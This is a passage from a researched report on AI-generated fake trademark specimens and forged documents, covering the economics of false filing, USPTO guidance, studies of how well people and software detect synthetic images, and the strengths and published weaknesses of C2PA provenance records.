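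The most direct test is whether the goods can be bought, but examiners rarely check this. A fake shop can display a price and a shopping cart, so looking at the page is no longer much better than looking at the photograph. Someone has to place an order or ask a source the seller does not control.

### The effect on the false filer's profit

In the base example of the false filer's inequality, with a $1,000 entry, a $350 fee, a $50 fabrication cost and no penalty, filing pays if the chance of being caught is below 60%. If a model cuts the cost of fabrication to nothing, the break-even chance becomes

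(1,000 − 350 − 0) / (1,000 + 0) = 65%.

Five points is a small change. Pasting a logo onto a photograph was already cheap, and the application fee was always most of the cost. A hundred applications would still cost $35,000 in fees.

A lower chance of being caught matters more than free fabrication. Each percentage-point fall in the chance of detection, *d*, adds (*V* + *S*)/100 to the expected profit on an application, or $10 in this example. A five-point fall is worth as much as the $50 saved on fabrication. If cleaner evidence cut *d* from 50% to 30%, the expected profit would rise by $200.

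Beebe and Fromer's 2017 clothing sample gives a rough idea of how large the fall could be. Of the 145 applications with signs of fabrication other than a nonsense name, 35 (24%) registered. Of another 99 whose only counted sign was a nonsense name, 60 (61%) registered, by subtraction. With the $800 subsidy, the $225 fee and the assumed $50 cost of fabrication, the average result per application would be as follows.

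| Case | Share registered | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs, fabrication costs $50 | 24% | −$82 |
| Visible signs, fabrication is free | 24% | −$32 |
| No visible signs, fabrication costs $50 | 61% | +$210 |

Even if fabrication had been free, the crude filers would still have lost money, but removing the visible signs could have made them a good profit. The gap between the 24% and 61% success rates probably overstates the benefit, because many of the 99 may have been honest sellers with odd names. But filers at 24% needed only about 34% to break even, so closing a little over a quarter of the gap would have been enough.

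These figures assume one specimen per application. A model saves a forger much more when the registry demands a lot of proof at once, as in a directed audit. At $50 an item, fabricating proof for thirty items would cost $1,500, more than the entry is worth in the example, though a forger who reused one label design would pay less. With a model the cost is close to zero, so a long list of demands no longer deters forgers much by itself, though it still takes up an honest owner's time.

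### The USPTO's rules on AI-made specimens

USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024) applies existing rules to AI; the office has not written separate ones. It warns applicants not to submit AI-generated specimens, because such images are not evidence of real sales. The warning also covers other AI-generated evidence of things that do not exist in the marketplace.

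Applicants may use AI to draft documents and generally do not have to tell the office unless it asks. But the duty of reasonable inquiry still applies, and trusting the tool's output does not satisfy it. An AI system cannot sign, hold a filing account or register as a lawyer's support staff. If someone breaks the certification rule, the office can strike the document, refer a practitioner for discipline or terminate the proceedings.

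*Trademark Specimens & Drawings* (2026), by the software vendor GleanMark, reports stricter rules in a December 2025 revision of the examiners' manual, which explicitly rejects AI-generated images that do not reflect actual commercial use and requires applicants to support edited or generated images with more evidence.

The official record does not support this. The USPTO published the revision in November 2025 and the next edition in May 2026. USPTO's *TMEP Highlights* (2025), which summarises the November changes, covers signatures, colour marks, foreign words, appeal briefs and several other subjects, but not specimens or AI. The summary lists only some of the changes, so it could have left out a small edit, but it would be strange to omit a significant tightening of the specimen rules. GleanMark's own earlier article (2025) described the November edition as mainly about case law and procedure.

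Much of what GleanMark calls new was already in the May 2024 manual, including the refusal of mockups, requests for supporting evidence and use of image searches. That edition's section on altered specimens does not mention AI, but an AI-generated image fits its term "digitally created". GleanMark seems to have described older rules as a response to AI. As of April 2026, the USPTO's web list of its AI guidance had no separate document on specimens. According to the USPTO's *Trademark Manual of Examining Procedure update now available* (2026), the May 2026 edition incorporates recent decisions and "clarifies or formalizes certain existing procedures".

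A new sentence in USPTO's *Trademark Manual of Examining Procedure* (2026) would matter less than GleanMark implies, because the manual's foreword states that its guidelines do not have the force of law. The statute still requires the owner to use the mark in commerce. An image of a sale that never happened does not meet that requirement, whether the applicant made it with a generative model or by hand.

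### Documented cases

The USPTO's first discipline order over AI concerned text. It reprimanded a patent attorney in August 2026 over invented citations. According to Nikolaidis, the citations were in a claim construction chart, a table that sets out how to read the wording of a patent. They referred to the patent's own record, whereas courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing imaginary cases.

Citation errors are fairly easy to prove, since anyone can open the record and look for the passage. A picture of a hat submitted as a specimen has no citation to check, so an examiner who wants to show that it is false has to establish that the hat was never on sale. A known case about citations is therefore little help in estimating how many false specimens get through.

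The USPTO's procedures also make synthetic specimens hard to count. Applicants generally do not have to disclose that they used AI, and examiners refuse generated images on the same legal ground as images edited by hand, so the refusal figures do not distinguish the two. GAO cites 12,973 refusals for fraudulent specimens among about 2.15 million applications filed from 2012 to 2017, or 0.6%. If that share fell now, it could mean that fewer people were fabricating specimens or that they were doing it better.

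The vendors' evidence is no more precise. GleanMark's list of the ten most common reasons for refusing a specimen puts digital creation or alteration first and "AI-generated or staged image" last. GleanMark gives no numbers and does not explain how it made the ranking, and the refusal of a generated image could fit either category.

### Honest uses and honest errors

Many sellers have ordinary reasons to use generated pictures. The T-shirt firm might photograph one shirt on a hanger and use a generative model to show it on a person, because hiring someone to wear it would cost more than the shirt. If the firm puts that picture on its website next to its name, a price and a shopping cart, a screenshot of the page shows what customers really see.

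The 2024 guidance, read literally, might rule out this screenshot, since it says that AI-generated specimens do not show actual use. The manual's approach to retouched images is more sensible. An examiner who confirms that the product exists and carries the mark may accept the specimen, and must note in the file which pages they checked. But the examiner does not have to search, and the Inspector General found that examiners differed widely in how often they refused specimens as altered. An honest seller would do better to send a plain photograph of the shirt and its label, which takes a minute and avoids the question.

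A generated picture can also harm an honest application. A model that redraws a shirt may change a letter on its label or the shape of the logo, and the seller may not notice. The USPTO requires the specimen to show the same mark as the application, so it could refuse the specimen even if the seller has sold the shirts for years.

Text carries the same risk. Suppose the firm asks an AI assistant to fill in its application, and the assistant adds hats and belts because clothing shops often sell them. If the owner signs without checking the list, the register gains another overclaim, though nobody intended to deceive. The reprimanded patent attorney may have made this kind of mistake, since a reprimand fits carelessness better than fraud. The person who signs is still responsible, but the USPTO usually remedies an overclaim by deleting the goods five years or more later, if an audit happens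 to select the registration.

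## How well people and software recognise synthetic images and documents

As generated pictures lose the visible flaws that examiners look for, a registry could use software that searches for less visible ones, or ask a general AI model whether a picture is genuine. In tests published in 2026 on material like that sent to registries, the better tools caught roughly 45% to 75% of synthetic images. People caught a similar share but wrongly rejected many more genuine images.

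### Four kinds of detector

The most common detector is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell real images from synthetic ones. Its developer collects real photographs and makes a synthetic version of each, sometimes by running the photograph through the part of an image generator that compresses and rebuilds pictures. The two versions look almost identical, so the program has to learn the faint patterns that the generator leaves in the pixels. The classifier then scores each new image and flags it if the score is above a threshold the user sets. A lower threshold catches more synthetic images but also flags more genuine ones. New generators may leave different patterns, so the fairest tests use images from generators that were not in the training data.

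Forensic tests look for signs that someone changed part of a file. JPEG compression discards some detail in each small block of a picture, and a pasted logo may have lost more or less detail than the photograph around it. Software can also look for unnaturally sharp edges around altered text, but *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI editing tools can change a document without leaving them. Ordinary handling can also look like tampering. *DocQT* (2026), a study of software that marks altered areas in documents, found that unfamiliar compression settings contributed significantly to false alarms. The standard version wrongly marked about 564 of every million unaltered pixels, against 87 for a version trained on the settings found in real documents. Scores varied widely between collections. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.900 on one set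 of receipts and 0.259 on another.

Some generators hide a watermark, a pattern that people cannot see, in the images they produce, and a matching program can look for it. Google's SynthID is one example. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, note that not every commercial generator adds a mark and that models people run on their own computers skip it. Someone can also remove it by redrawing the image slightly with such a model. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that an image is synthetic, but not finding one means little. (Signed records of origin, which travel with the file, are a separate tool.)

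A registry can also ask a general model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whether an image is synthetic. These models need no special training for the task, and they can use what a picture shows as well as its pixels.

### Tests on documents and product photographs

Fu and colleagues tested six classifiers on 545 photographs of books, receipts, tickets and other documents, and on 545 everyday photographs. They made synthetic versions of every picture with four recent generators and one older component that developers often use for training, then saved them as JPEG files. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pictures. The best classifier caught 72.7% of the synthetic everyday photographs but 59.4% of the synthetic documents.

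This classifier's detection rate varied widely around the average. It caught 95% of the documents rebuilt by the older component, which resembles its training data, but only 23% of those that the generator FLUX.1-dev had altered lightly. It also did better on parts of a page crowded with text (63%) than on blank parts (45%), probably because blank paper holds few traces. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% required a lower threshold for the crowded parts than for the blank ones. An office that used one threshold for T-shirt photographs and dense invoices would probably get a different false positive rate for each.

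Fu and colleagues then ran nine published detectors on 27,000 synthetic documents, made by 13 generation methods and mixed with equal numbers of genuine ones. The detectors' average accuracy ranged from 50.6% to 70.2%, where guessing would score 50%. On documents that GPT-Image-2, a 2026 OpenAI generator, created from scratch, eight of the nine scored between 47% and 52%.

The worst results were for born-digital documents, files that never existed on paper. When an AI tool had edited the text in such documents, no detector scored above about 51%. The classifier that did best on photographed documents scored only 23.9% on one of the two sets used in this test. Half of that set was genuine, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged more than half of the genuine documents. This matters to trademark registries because a screenshot of a web page, one of the USPTO's standard specimens, is also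 born-digital.

Training on documents helps. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on 46,000 document photographs and focused it on areas with dense text. It averaged 85.3% on the same collection and scored 83.9% on GPT-Image-2, which was not used in its training, but only 65.6% and 50.0% on the two born-digital sets. Another new detector, *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), has a reported accuracy of 95.77% on GPT-Image-2 pictures, so detectors can catch up with generators, at least one generator at a time. However, an accuracy figure does not show how many genuine pictures a tool would flag, which a registry needs to know before using it.

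Tan and colleagues tested general models on pictures closer to a seller's product photograph. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people send in consumer disputes, including faulty products, damaged clothing, delivered parcels and receipts. A model described each photograph, and six image generators made 1,200 synthetic images from the descriptions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL judged all 1,400 images.

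None of the four flagged any real photographs as synthetic, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic ones. They caught 98% of the images generated by Qwen-Image-Plus and 6% of those generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image. Three trained classifiers caught 0%, 1% and 9% of the synthetic images, although one dates from 2020 and another from 2023.

Asking several models is of limited help because they often miss the same images. All four models missed the same 39% of the synthetic images. If their mistakes had been independent, that share would have been about 10%.

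### Identity cards printed on plastic

A company or land registry may ask for a photograph of an identity card. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, made 140 false cards by using an AI editor to replace the text and portraits on reference designs. They printed the cards on PVC and photographed each with four devices. They tested nine models, which had seen none of the designs, on these 560 photographs and 136 photographs of genuine cards. Printing and photographing a card probably removes some of the traces that an AI editor leaves in a file, so this is a harder test than most.

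Five of the nine systems were trained detectors. At their default thresholds, they missed 25% to 32% of the false cards and wrongly rejected 32% to 82% of the genuine ones. The four general models wrongly rejected fewer genuine cards. GPT-5 missed 37% of the false cards and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 24% and wrongly rejected 18%.

Stricter settings made the tools unusable. To let through only 1% of false cards, every model would have to reject more than 70% of genuine ones. GPT-5 would reject 26% of genuine cards even if the registry let through 10% of false ones. The four photographs of each card are not independent tests, and companies have since replaced several of these models, so the exact rates matter less than the steep trade-off.

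Vinogradov (2026) concludes in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available generators imitate the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features. This finding is less reassuring for a registry that receives only a photograph than for an official who holds the card, because many of those features may not be visible in a photograph.

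### How well people judge

Tan and colleagues showed 136 members of the public 20 pictures each, half of them synthetic. Participants marked 5% of their answers "unsure" and got 64.8% of the rest right. They missed 35% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly rejected 36% of the real ones. They caught 48.5% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, about what guessing would achieve.

Receipts caused the most false alarms. People wrongly rejected 51% of the real ones, often because of creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on cheap thermal paper. An examiner who learns to distrust untidy documents would also reject genuine ones from honest small firms.

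People noticed some things the models missed. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly cut tomatoes, and a participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together. All four models judged it real with high confidence. Examiners use this kind of common sense when they ask whether one brand would sell both fire extinguishers and eyeglasses.

Subject expertise did not help much in a small study by Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*. They used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 published laboratory images so that each appeared to show the opposite result, then mixed these with the originals and showed them to 24 researchers who regularly review papers. The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time. The study excluded failed forgeries, which made the test harder, but a forger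 would discard them too.

Training may help people mistake fewer real images for fakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 US intelligence analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson on common flaws in generated images. Before the lesson, the analysts called about a third of the real photographs fake. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because they made fewer of these errors. The pictures showed people, and the clear gain was in close-up portraits, so the lesson might not carry over to photos of products or to invoices.

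The largest study of professional document checkers predates this generation of image models. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested staff from more than 40 countries on morphed passport photographs, which blend two faces so that both people can use one document. The 469 professionals averaged 64.1% accuracy when they could compare the picture with a trusted photograph of the traveller. Without one, 410 of them averaged 59.0%. A group of students scored 56.9% with the trusted photograph. Staff who handle passport and visa applications, the nearest equivalent to a registry examiner, scored 63.5% with the trusted photograph and 56.7% without it.

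Years of training made no clear difference, but individual scores ranged from about 20% to over 99%. A registry might therefore gain more by testing its examiners and giving suspicious files to the best ones than by training everyone.

In these studies the judges knew that some pictures were false. Examiners usually assume that a file is honest, as did the participants in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms belonging to one person. AI agents replaced the name, address and identity numbers with those of three invented loan applicants and left the amounts and dates unchanged. Three people with lending experience each reviewed one applicant's documents, without knowing that anyone had altered them.

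The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the files as clear. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) gave a reason that pointed to a real alteration. All 14 concerned numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. No reviewer identified a forgery from its appearance, and several complained about shading that the genuine statements also had.

The reviewers were much better at spotting contradictions within a file than between files. They reported 9 of 23 files that contradicted themselves, but 5 of 78 that contradicted only another document in the bundle. Software can easily compare numbers across documents, so a registry that receives bundles could automate that check. But a more careful forger would use the same false number throughout, and the 31 files with no contradiction drew no justified suspicion. The study was small, and it included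 no genuine files, so it could not measure a false positive rate. Ren and colleagues work for a company that sells detection software.

### How many flags would be right

Honest filings far outnumber false ones, so image detectors have the same problem as the USPTO's AI monitor. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 filings, 5% of which contain fabricated evidence. Assume for now that all the fabricated evidence is synthetic and none of the honest evidence is. A detector that catches 90% of the 5,000 false filings and wrongly flags 5% of the 95,000 honest ones produces 4,500 correct flags and 4,750 incorrect ones, so slightly under half of its flags are correct.

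In general, if *p* is the share of filings that are false, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In Fu and colleagues' best result on documents, the detector caught about 60% of synthetic items (*t*) and wrongly flagged about 5% of genuine ones (*f*). At those rates it would flag 3,000 false filings and 4,750 honest ones, so 39% of its flags would be correct. The table shows the formula's results for the other tests, again assuming that 5% of the items are synthetic.

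| Test | Who or what judged | Synthetic items caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, photographed documents | Best of six classifiers | 59% | 5% | 38% |
| Das and colleagues, identity cards | GPT-5 | 63% | 6% | 36% |
| Das and colleagues, identity cards | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 3% | 55% |
| Das and colleagues, identity cards | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 18% | 18% |
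| Tan and colleagues, dispute photographs | Four general models (average) | 44% | 0% | 61% or more |
| Tan and colleagues, dispute photographs | 136 members of the public | 65% | 36% | 9% |
| Kamali and colleagues, pictures of people | 32 analysts before training | 78% | 33% | 11% |

The general models look best in Tan and colleagues' test because they flagged no real photographs as synthetic. But the test included only 200 real photographs, so an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5% could easily have gone unnoticed, and the 61% figure assumes that rate. The real photographs also came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them during training.

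The results change a lot with *p*. If 14% of filings were false, which is the upper end of the range that Beebe and Fromer's 2017 sample supports, 66% of the 60% detector's flags would be right. If only 1% were false, 11% would be right. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, made the same calculation for three free detectors on pictures of laboratory protein tests. The best one caught 46 of 48 generated pictures but also flagged 22 of 48 genuine ones. If one picture in ten were generated, 19% of its flags would be right. If one in 200 were generated, 1% would be right.

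When Gosselin cut the same pictures in half, that detector's false flags fell from 22 to 4 and its misses rose from 2 to 20. A published rate for clean images may not apply to files that applicants have cropped, compressed or photographed in the usual ways, so a registry would have to test a detector on such files.

### Refusing applications and choosing cases for review

Automatic refusal would be a poor use of these tools. With the 60% detector, a registry would refuse 4,750 honest applicants to stop 3,000 false ones. At the USPTO, an honest applicant could send another photograph and lose only some time, but a fabricator could also send another generated picture. The harm to honest applicants would be much greater in a registry where refusal is final or an appeal is expensive.

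Suppose an office refused filings automatically only if at least 95% of flags were right. A detector that catches 60% of the false filings could then wrongly flag no more than 158 of the 95,000 honest ones, or about one in 600. To show that the detector's false-flag rate was that low, the office would need to run it on about 1,800 genuine files without any false flags. Tan and colleagues used 200 genuine images, and Das and colleagues used 136.

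Scores are more useful for choosing which files a person should look at. With the 60% detector, the office would review only the 7,750 flagged files instead of all 100,000, and about two in five of those would be false, instead of one in twenty. The other 92,250 would still contain 2,000 false filings, so the office should not treat a low score as proof that a file is genuine.

The gain depends on what the reviewer checks. If the reviewer only looks at the picture again, and is as accurate as Tan and colleagues' participants, about 1,960 of the 3,000 false filings and 1,700 of the 4,750 honest ones would still be flagged. Only 54% of the remaining flags would be right, and the office would have dropped more than 1,000 correct ones. This assumes that people and software make unrelated mistakes, but Tan and colleagues found a weak link between them. The reviewer would do better to check something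 the software did not, such as whether the numbers in the documents agree or whether shops sell the product.

The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary from an EU-funded border security project, recommends accepting an algorithm's verdict when it is confident and sending uncertain cases to people. That works only if the confidence is reliable. In Tan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its stated confidence was 5 out of 7, and 29% of the time when it was 7. A registry that followed the recommendation with that model would have trusted it most where it was least accurate. The registry would first need to compare the model's confidence scores with the results of past investigations.

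### Why a synthetic picture can support a true claim

The calculations so far assumed that honest applicants send no synthetic pictures, but some do. Suppose that a tenth of the 95,000 honest applicants used AI to tidy a photograph, and that the 60% detector flags those pictures at the same rate as fabricated ones. It would flag 5,700 of these applicants, 4,275 other honest ones and 3,000 fabricators, so only 23% of the applicants it flagged would have sent false evidence.

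A better detector would not solve this problem. One that recognised every synthetic image and never flagged a genuine photograph would flag all 5,000 fabricators and all 9,500 honest applicants who had used AI, so 34% of its flags would be for false evidence. If half of the fabricators made their evidence without AI, the detector would miss them and the share would fall to 21%. These honest applicants would also be treated worse as the software improved, because a weak detector would miss some of their pictures.

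The experiments contain examples of both mistakes. Das and colleagues' 560 pictures of false cards are real photographs of cards that nobody issued. A tool that checked only for AI-generated pictures would be correct not to flag them. In Fu and colleagues' first test, the older component rebuilt each document without any instruction to change its content. The rebuilt documents count as synthetic, and the best classifier flagged 95% of them, but a receipt rebuilt this way could still record a real sale. The loan documents in Ren and colleagues' study fall in between, because the balances were real but belonged to someone else.

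A registry could avoid the difficulty by banning all AI-made or AI-edited pictures, as the USPTO's guidance comes close to doing. Detectors would then test for what the rule prohibits. But the rule would cover only how applicants prepare pictures, and enforcing it would not establish whether the T-shirt firm sells hats.

The fairest response to a flag, for honest applicants, is to ask for more evidence without accusing them. The T-shirt firm could send the photograph it took before it replaced the kitchen table with a white background. That would help an honest seller who had kept the file, but a fabricator could generate an "original" too. A listing for the hats on the website of a shop the firm does not control would be better evidence, regardless of how the firm made its own picture.

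## Requiring evidence to carry a record of its origin

A detector has to infer where a picture came from. A registry can avoid some of that guesswork by asking the applicant for provenance, a record of where, when and how someone made the evidence and what happened to it afterwards. The USPTO already asks for a little of this information when the evidence is a web page.

### A web address and a date

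Under the USPTO's rule on specimens, 37 CFR 2.56(c), "A webpage must include the URL and access or print date." The office published the rule in July 2019 as part of a package that made electronic filing compulsory. The rule took effect on 15 February 2020 after two delays, the second announced in *Changes to the Trademark Rules of Practice To Mandate Electronic Filing* (2019). The office said the specimen changes codified existing requirements. Three lawyers cited by JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, thought the changes were probably a response to the large number of photographs with digitally added brand names.

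The rule adds little work for an honest applicant. If the T-shirt firm submits a screenshot of its shop, it can type the web address and the date into two boxes on the form. If it forgets, the USPTO refuses the specimen, but the firm can supply the details later in a signed statement.

USPTO's *TMEP 904.03(i)* (2024) explains that the office wants the address and date so it can verify pages that may soon change. An examiner can open the page, check whether it offers the shirts under that name, and look for older copies in the Wayback Machine. Staff can also search for other applications that cite the same website, which helps them find specimen farms.

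The applicant types in the date, which shows when they viewed the page, not when the page first appeared or when anyone first bought a shirt. An examiner can ask for publication dates, but under the USPTO's *Examination of Specimens for Use in Commerce* (2019) normally does so only when refusing the specimen. The rule does not require the examiner to open the address, and a specimen farm can give real addresses.

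There is also a large exception for pages that include a photograph of the mark on the goods or their packaging. If the photograph would be acceptable by itself, the page needs no address or date. Someone who generates a fake picture of a labelled shirt and puts it on a page could therefore leave out the address, although the 2019 guide treats a missing address as a possible sign of a mockup.

### How a signed record works

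A photograph can carry a much fuller record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for such records, which it calls Content Credentials, and an explainer of the process for general readers.

Suppose the owner of the T-shirt firm photographs a shirt with a phone that supports the standard. The camera software writes statements about the picture, called assertions, such as when the phone took it and whether AI was involved. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel would produce a different code.

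The software then bundles the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the phone. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A company that C2PA calls a certification authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to a particular product, such as a genuine copy of the phone's camera app. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which normally travels inside the picture file.

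A registry would check the picture with a program called a validator, which recalculates the hash, tests the signature against the public key, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. The recalculated hash will not match the recorded one if someone has changed the picture, and the signature test will fail if someone has changed the record.

The record can survive editing. If the owner replaces the kitchen table with a white background in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest that lists the AI edit and includes the record of the original photograph. An examiner could learn from this signed history that a camera took the original and an AI tool changed it later, whereas a detector would only flag the finished picture as partly synthetic. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026),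 recommends that checking tools also show where in the picture the edits fall. An examiner could then see whether the label was changed.

The history can have gaps. If the owner crops the picture in a program that does not support the standard, no entry records the crop. Under C2PA, the next supporting program to sign the file also vouches for the crop.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record, or the protected parts of the file, since the holder of a particular key signed them. It does not show that the record's statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. C2PA's own explainer warns that provenance "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true".

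One gap lies between the camera and the signing program. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), a program that signs images only in software, on a phone that its owner controls, signs whatever pixels it receives and cannot check whether they came from the camera's sensor. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, and that makers need to protect the process inside secure hardware.

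Secure hardware cannot establish that the scene in front of the camera is genuine. A secure camera pointed at the ROOZOOE jacket, with its false hanging tag, would produce a valid record of a false specimen. The same goes for the plastic identity cards in Das and colleagues' experiment, and perhaps for a good print of a generated picture. The signature gives a trademark examiner fairly strong evidence only that somebody photographed something physical.

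Requiring signed photographs would force a fabricator back to physical work, but the work is cheap. If a worker earning $6 an hour takes ten minutes to attach a printed tag and photograph it, signed photographs would add about $1 to the cost of each false application, on top of a $350 fee. A directed audit of thirty items would take five hours and cost the fabricator about $30. That is more than generating the images would cost, but far too little to make false filing unprofitable.

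The time of capture may be more useful. In a reexamination, a reliably dated photograph could show that the labelled hat existed by the relevant date, though not that anyone had bought it.

### Which devices sign, and how the records get lost

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing programs and some image generators also attach records of origin. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every photograph taken with their own camera app. The app has the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme, partly because the phones have a dedicated security chip. Sony has added signing to a professional video camera.

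Apple released its own version in September 2026. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026), the iPhone 18 Pro models can produce a "reference image", which Apple likens to a film negative and says guarantees that an iPhone's sensor captured the photograph at a specific time. Before the launch, Cult of Mac reported that the system apparently did not use C2PA's standard. If so, a registry that wanted signed photographs from both Pixel and iPhone owners would have to support two systems. Most applicants probably don't own either phone yet.

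Records are also easy to lose. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture strip them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Nobody seems to have published a measured loss rate, but the ordinary ways of preparing a specimen for the USPTO seem likely to lose the record. A screenshot of a shop page would not preserve the record attached to the product photograph on it. The USPTO also limits JPG specimens to 5 megabytes, so applicants whose phones produce larger files have to shrink them, and a program that does not support the standard would break the signature or drop the record.

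C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest online and hide a watermark in the picture that links to it. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that a watermark holds less information but can survive long enough to reconnect a picture with its fuller record. Young and colleagues consider this combination the most promising way to get reliable results. The combination helps only if the maker of the camera or program added the watermark. A registry would probably do better to accept the original file and check it on arrival.

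### Published weaknesses

In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They concluded that the standard did not yet meet its own security goals and that nobody should rely on it for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. They found problems in how the standard uses cryptography and in how loosely the programs that check it behave, but no fault with the underlying cryptography.

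The team found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without a validator detecting the change, which undermines a registry's use of signed photographs to prove an early date. The standard also allows makers to leave some data outside the signature's protection. The team changed the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location without flagging it.

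A user named Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made the image fail validation. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. Neither reported the revocation, because the standard makes checking for it optional.

Signed files can also start to fail validation as they get older. An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A record made for a trademark application could easily expire before the first audit, which happens at least five years after registration.

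A registry could solve some of these problems itself, since it would need only one validator and could set it to reject revoked certificates and ignore unprotected location data. It could check each file on the day it arrived and store the result, so a certificate's later expiry would not matter. It could not fix the timestamp, because its own clock would show when the file arrived, not when the camera took the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting a signed time inside the protected record. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, did not address their remaining concerns.

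### The EU duty to mark AI output

The European Union instead requires marks on synthetic material. Under Article 50(2) of its AI Act, companies that supply generative systems must mark their output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the duty now covers both groups.

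An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set the later date, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has also published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice. Cobalt notes that suppliers do not have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August.

A registry could check filings for these marks, including filings from outside Europe if suppliers find it simpler to mark everything. As with watermarks, finding a mark would be more informative than finding none, since a fabricator can use an older picture, a tool that ignores the law or a file that has lost its mark. Honest sellers' retouched photographs would also carry marks.

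### Photographs of workers in India

India has tried compulsory records of origin on a very large scale. Its rural employment scheme, MGNREGS, paid villagers for work on public projects, and local supervisors recorded who turned up. Someone could list people who had not worked and take some or all of their wages. In May 2022 the government made an attendance app compulsory, according to The Wire's *Two Photos or No Pay*. The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament that supervisors had to take two photographs a day at the worksite, each stamped with the time and location.

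On 8 July 2025 the ministry issued a circular about misuse of the app. The Wire reports that the circular lists irrelevant images, photographs of photographs, skipped afternoon sessions and attendance figures that did not match the pictures. SuperKalam, an exam-preparation site that summarised the news, adds that the numbers of men and women pictured sometimes differed from the attendance list. The app was supposed to block a day's attendance if the previous afternoon's photograph was missing. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* reports that many users got round this by uninstalling and reinstalling the app.

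Cryptographic signatures would have closed few of these gaps. When someone photographs an old photograph, the phone can still attach and sign the correct time and place. The app recorded when and where people took pictures, but the fraud was in what they photographed. A stricter app might have stopped the reinstallation trick, but National Herald's *Congress hits out at Centre over ‘operational problems’ in MGNREGA’s NMMS app* quotes an opposition politician's simpler objection, that fake workers could turn up twice a day to be photographed.

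The ministry responded by ordering human checks at four levels, from the village council up to the state government, according to IAS Score's *Manipulation in MGNREGS Digital Attendance System* (2025). It also called for disciplinary action against deliberate manipulation and let officials correct attendance lists before the scheme calculated wages, which, according to SuperKalam, only the head of a district could do before. That should help workers whose photographs failed to upload, but it also gives more officials the chance to add people who did not work.

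Without the photographs, the ministry would have had nothing to compare with the attendance lists. A mismatch in numbers is easy to spot, but only if someone checks. The published accounts do not show how common the abuses were or how much fraud the app prevented, so the case is better evidence of how a photograph rule fails than of how often it does. There was also little time to see whether the new checks worked, because the government repealed the scheme's founding law from 1 July 2026 and replaced it with a new one, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Historic Operationalisation of the VB–G RAM G Act Across All Rural Areas* (2026).

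### Applicants without a suitable device

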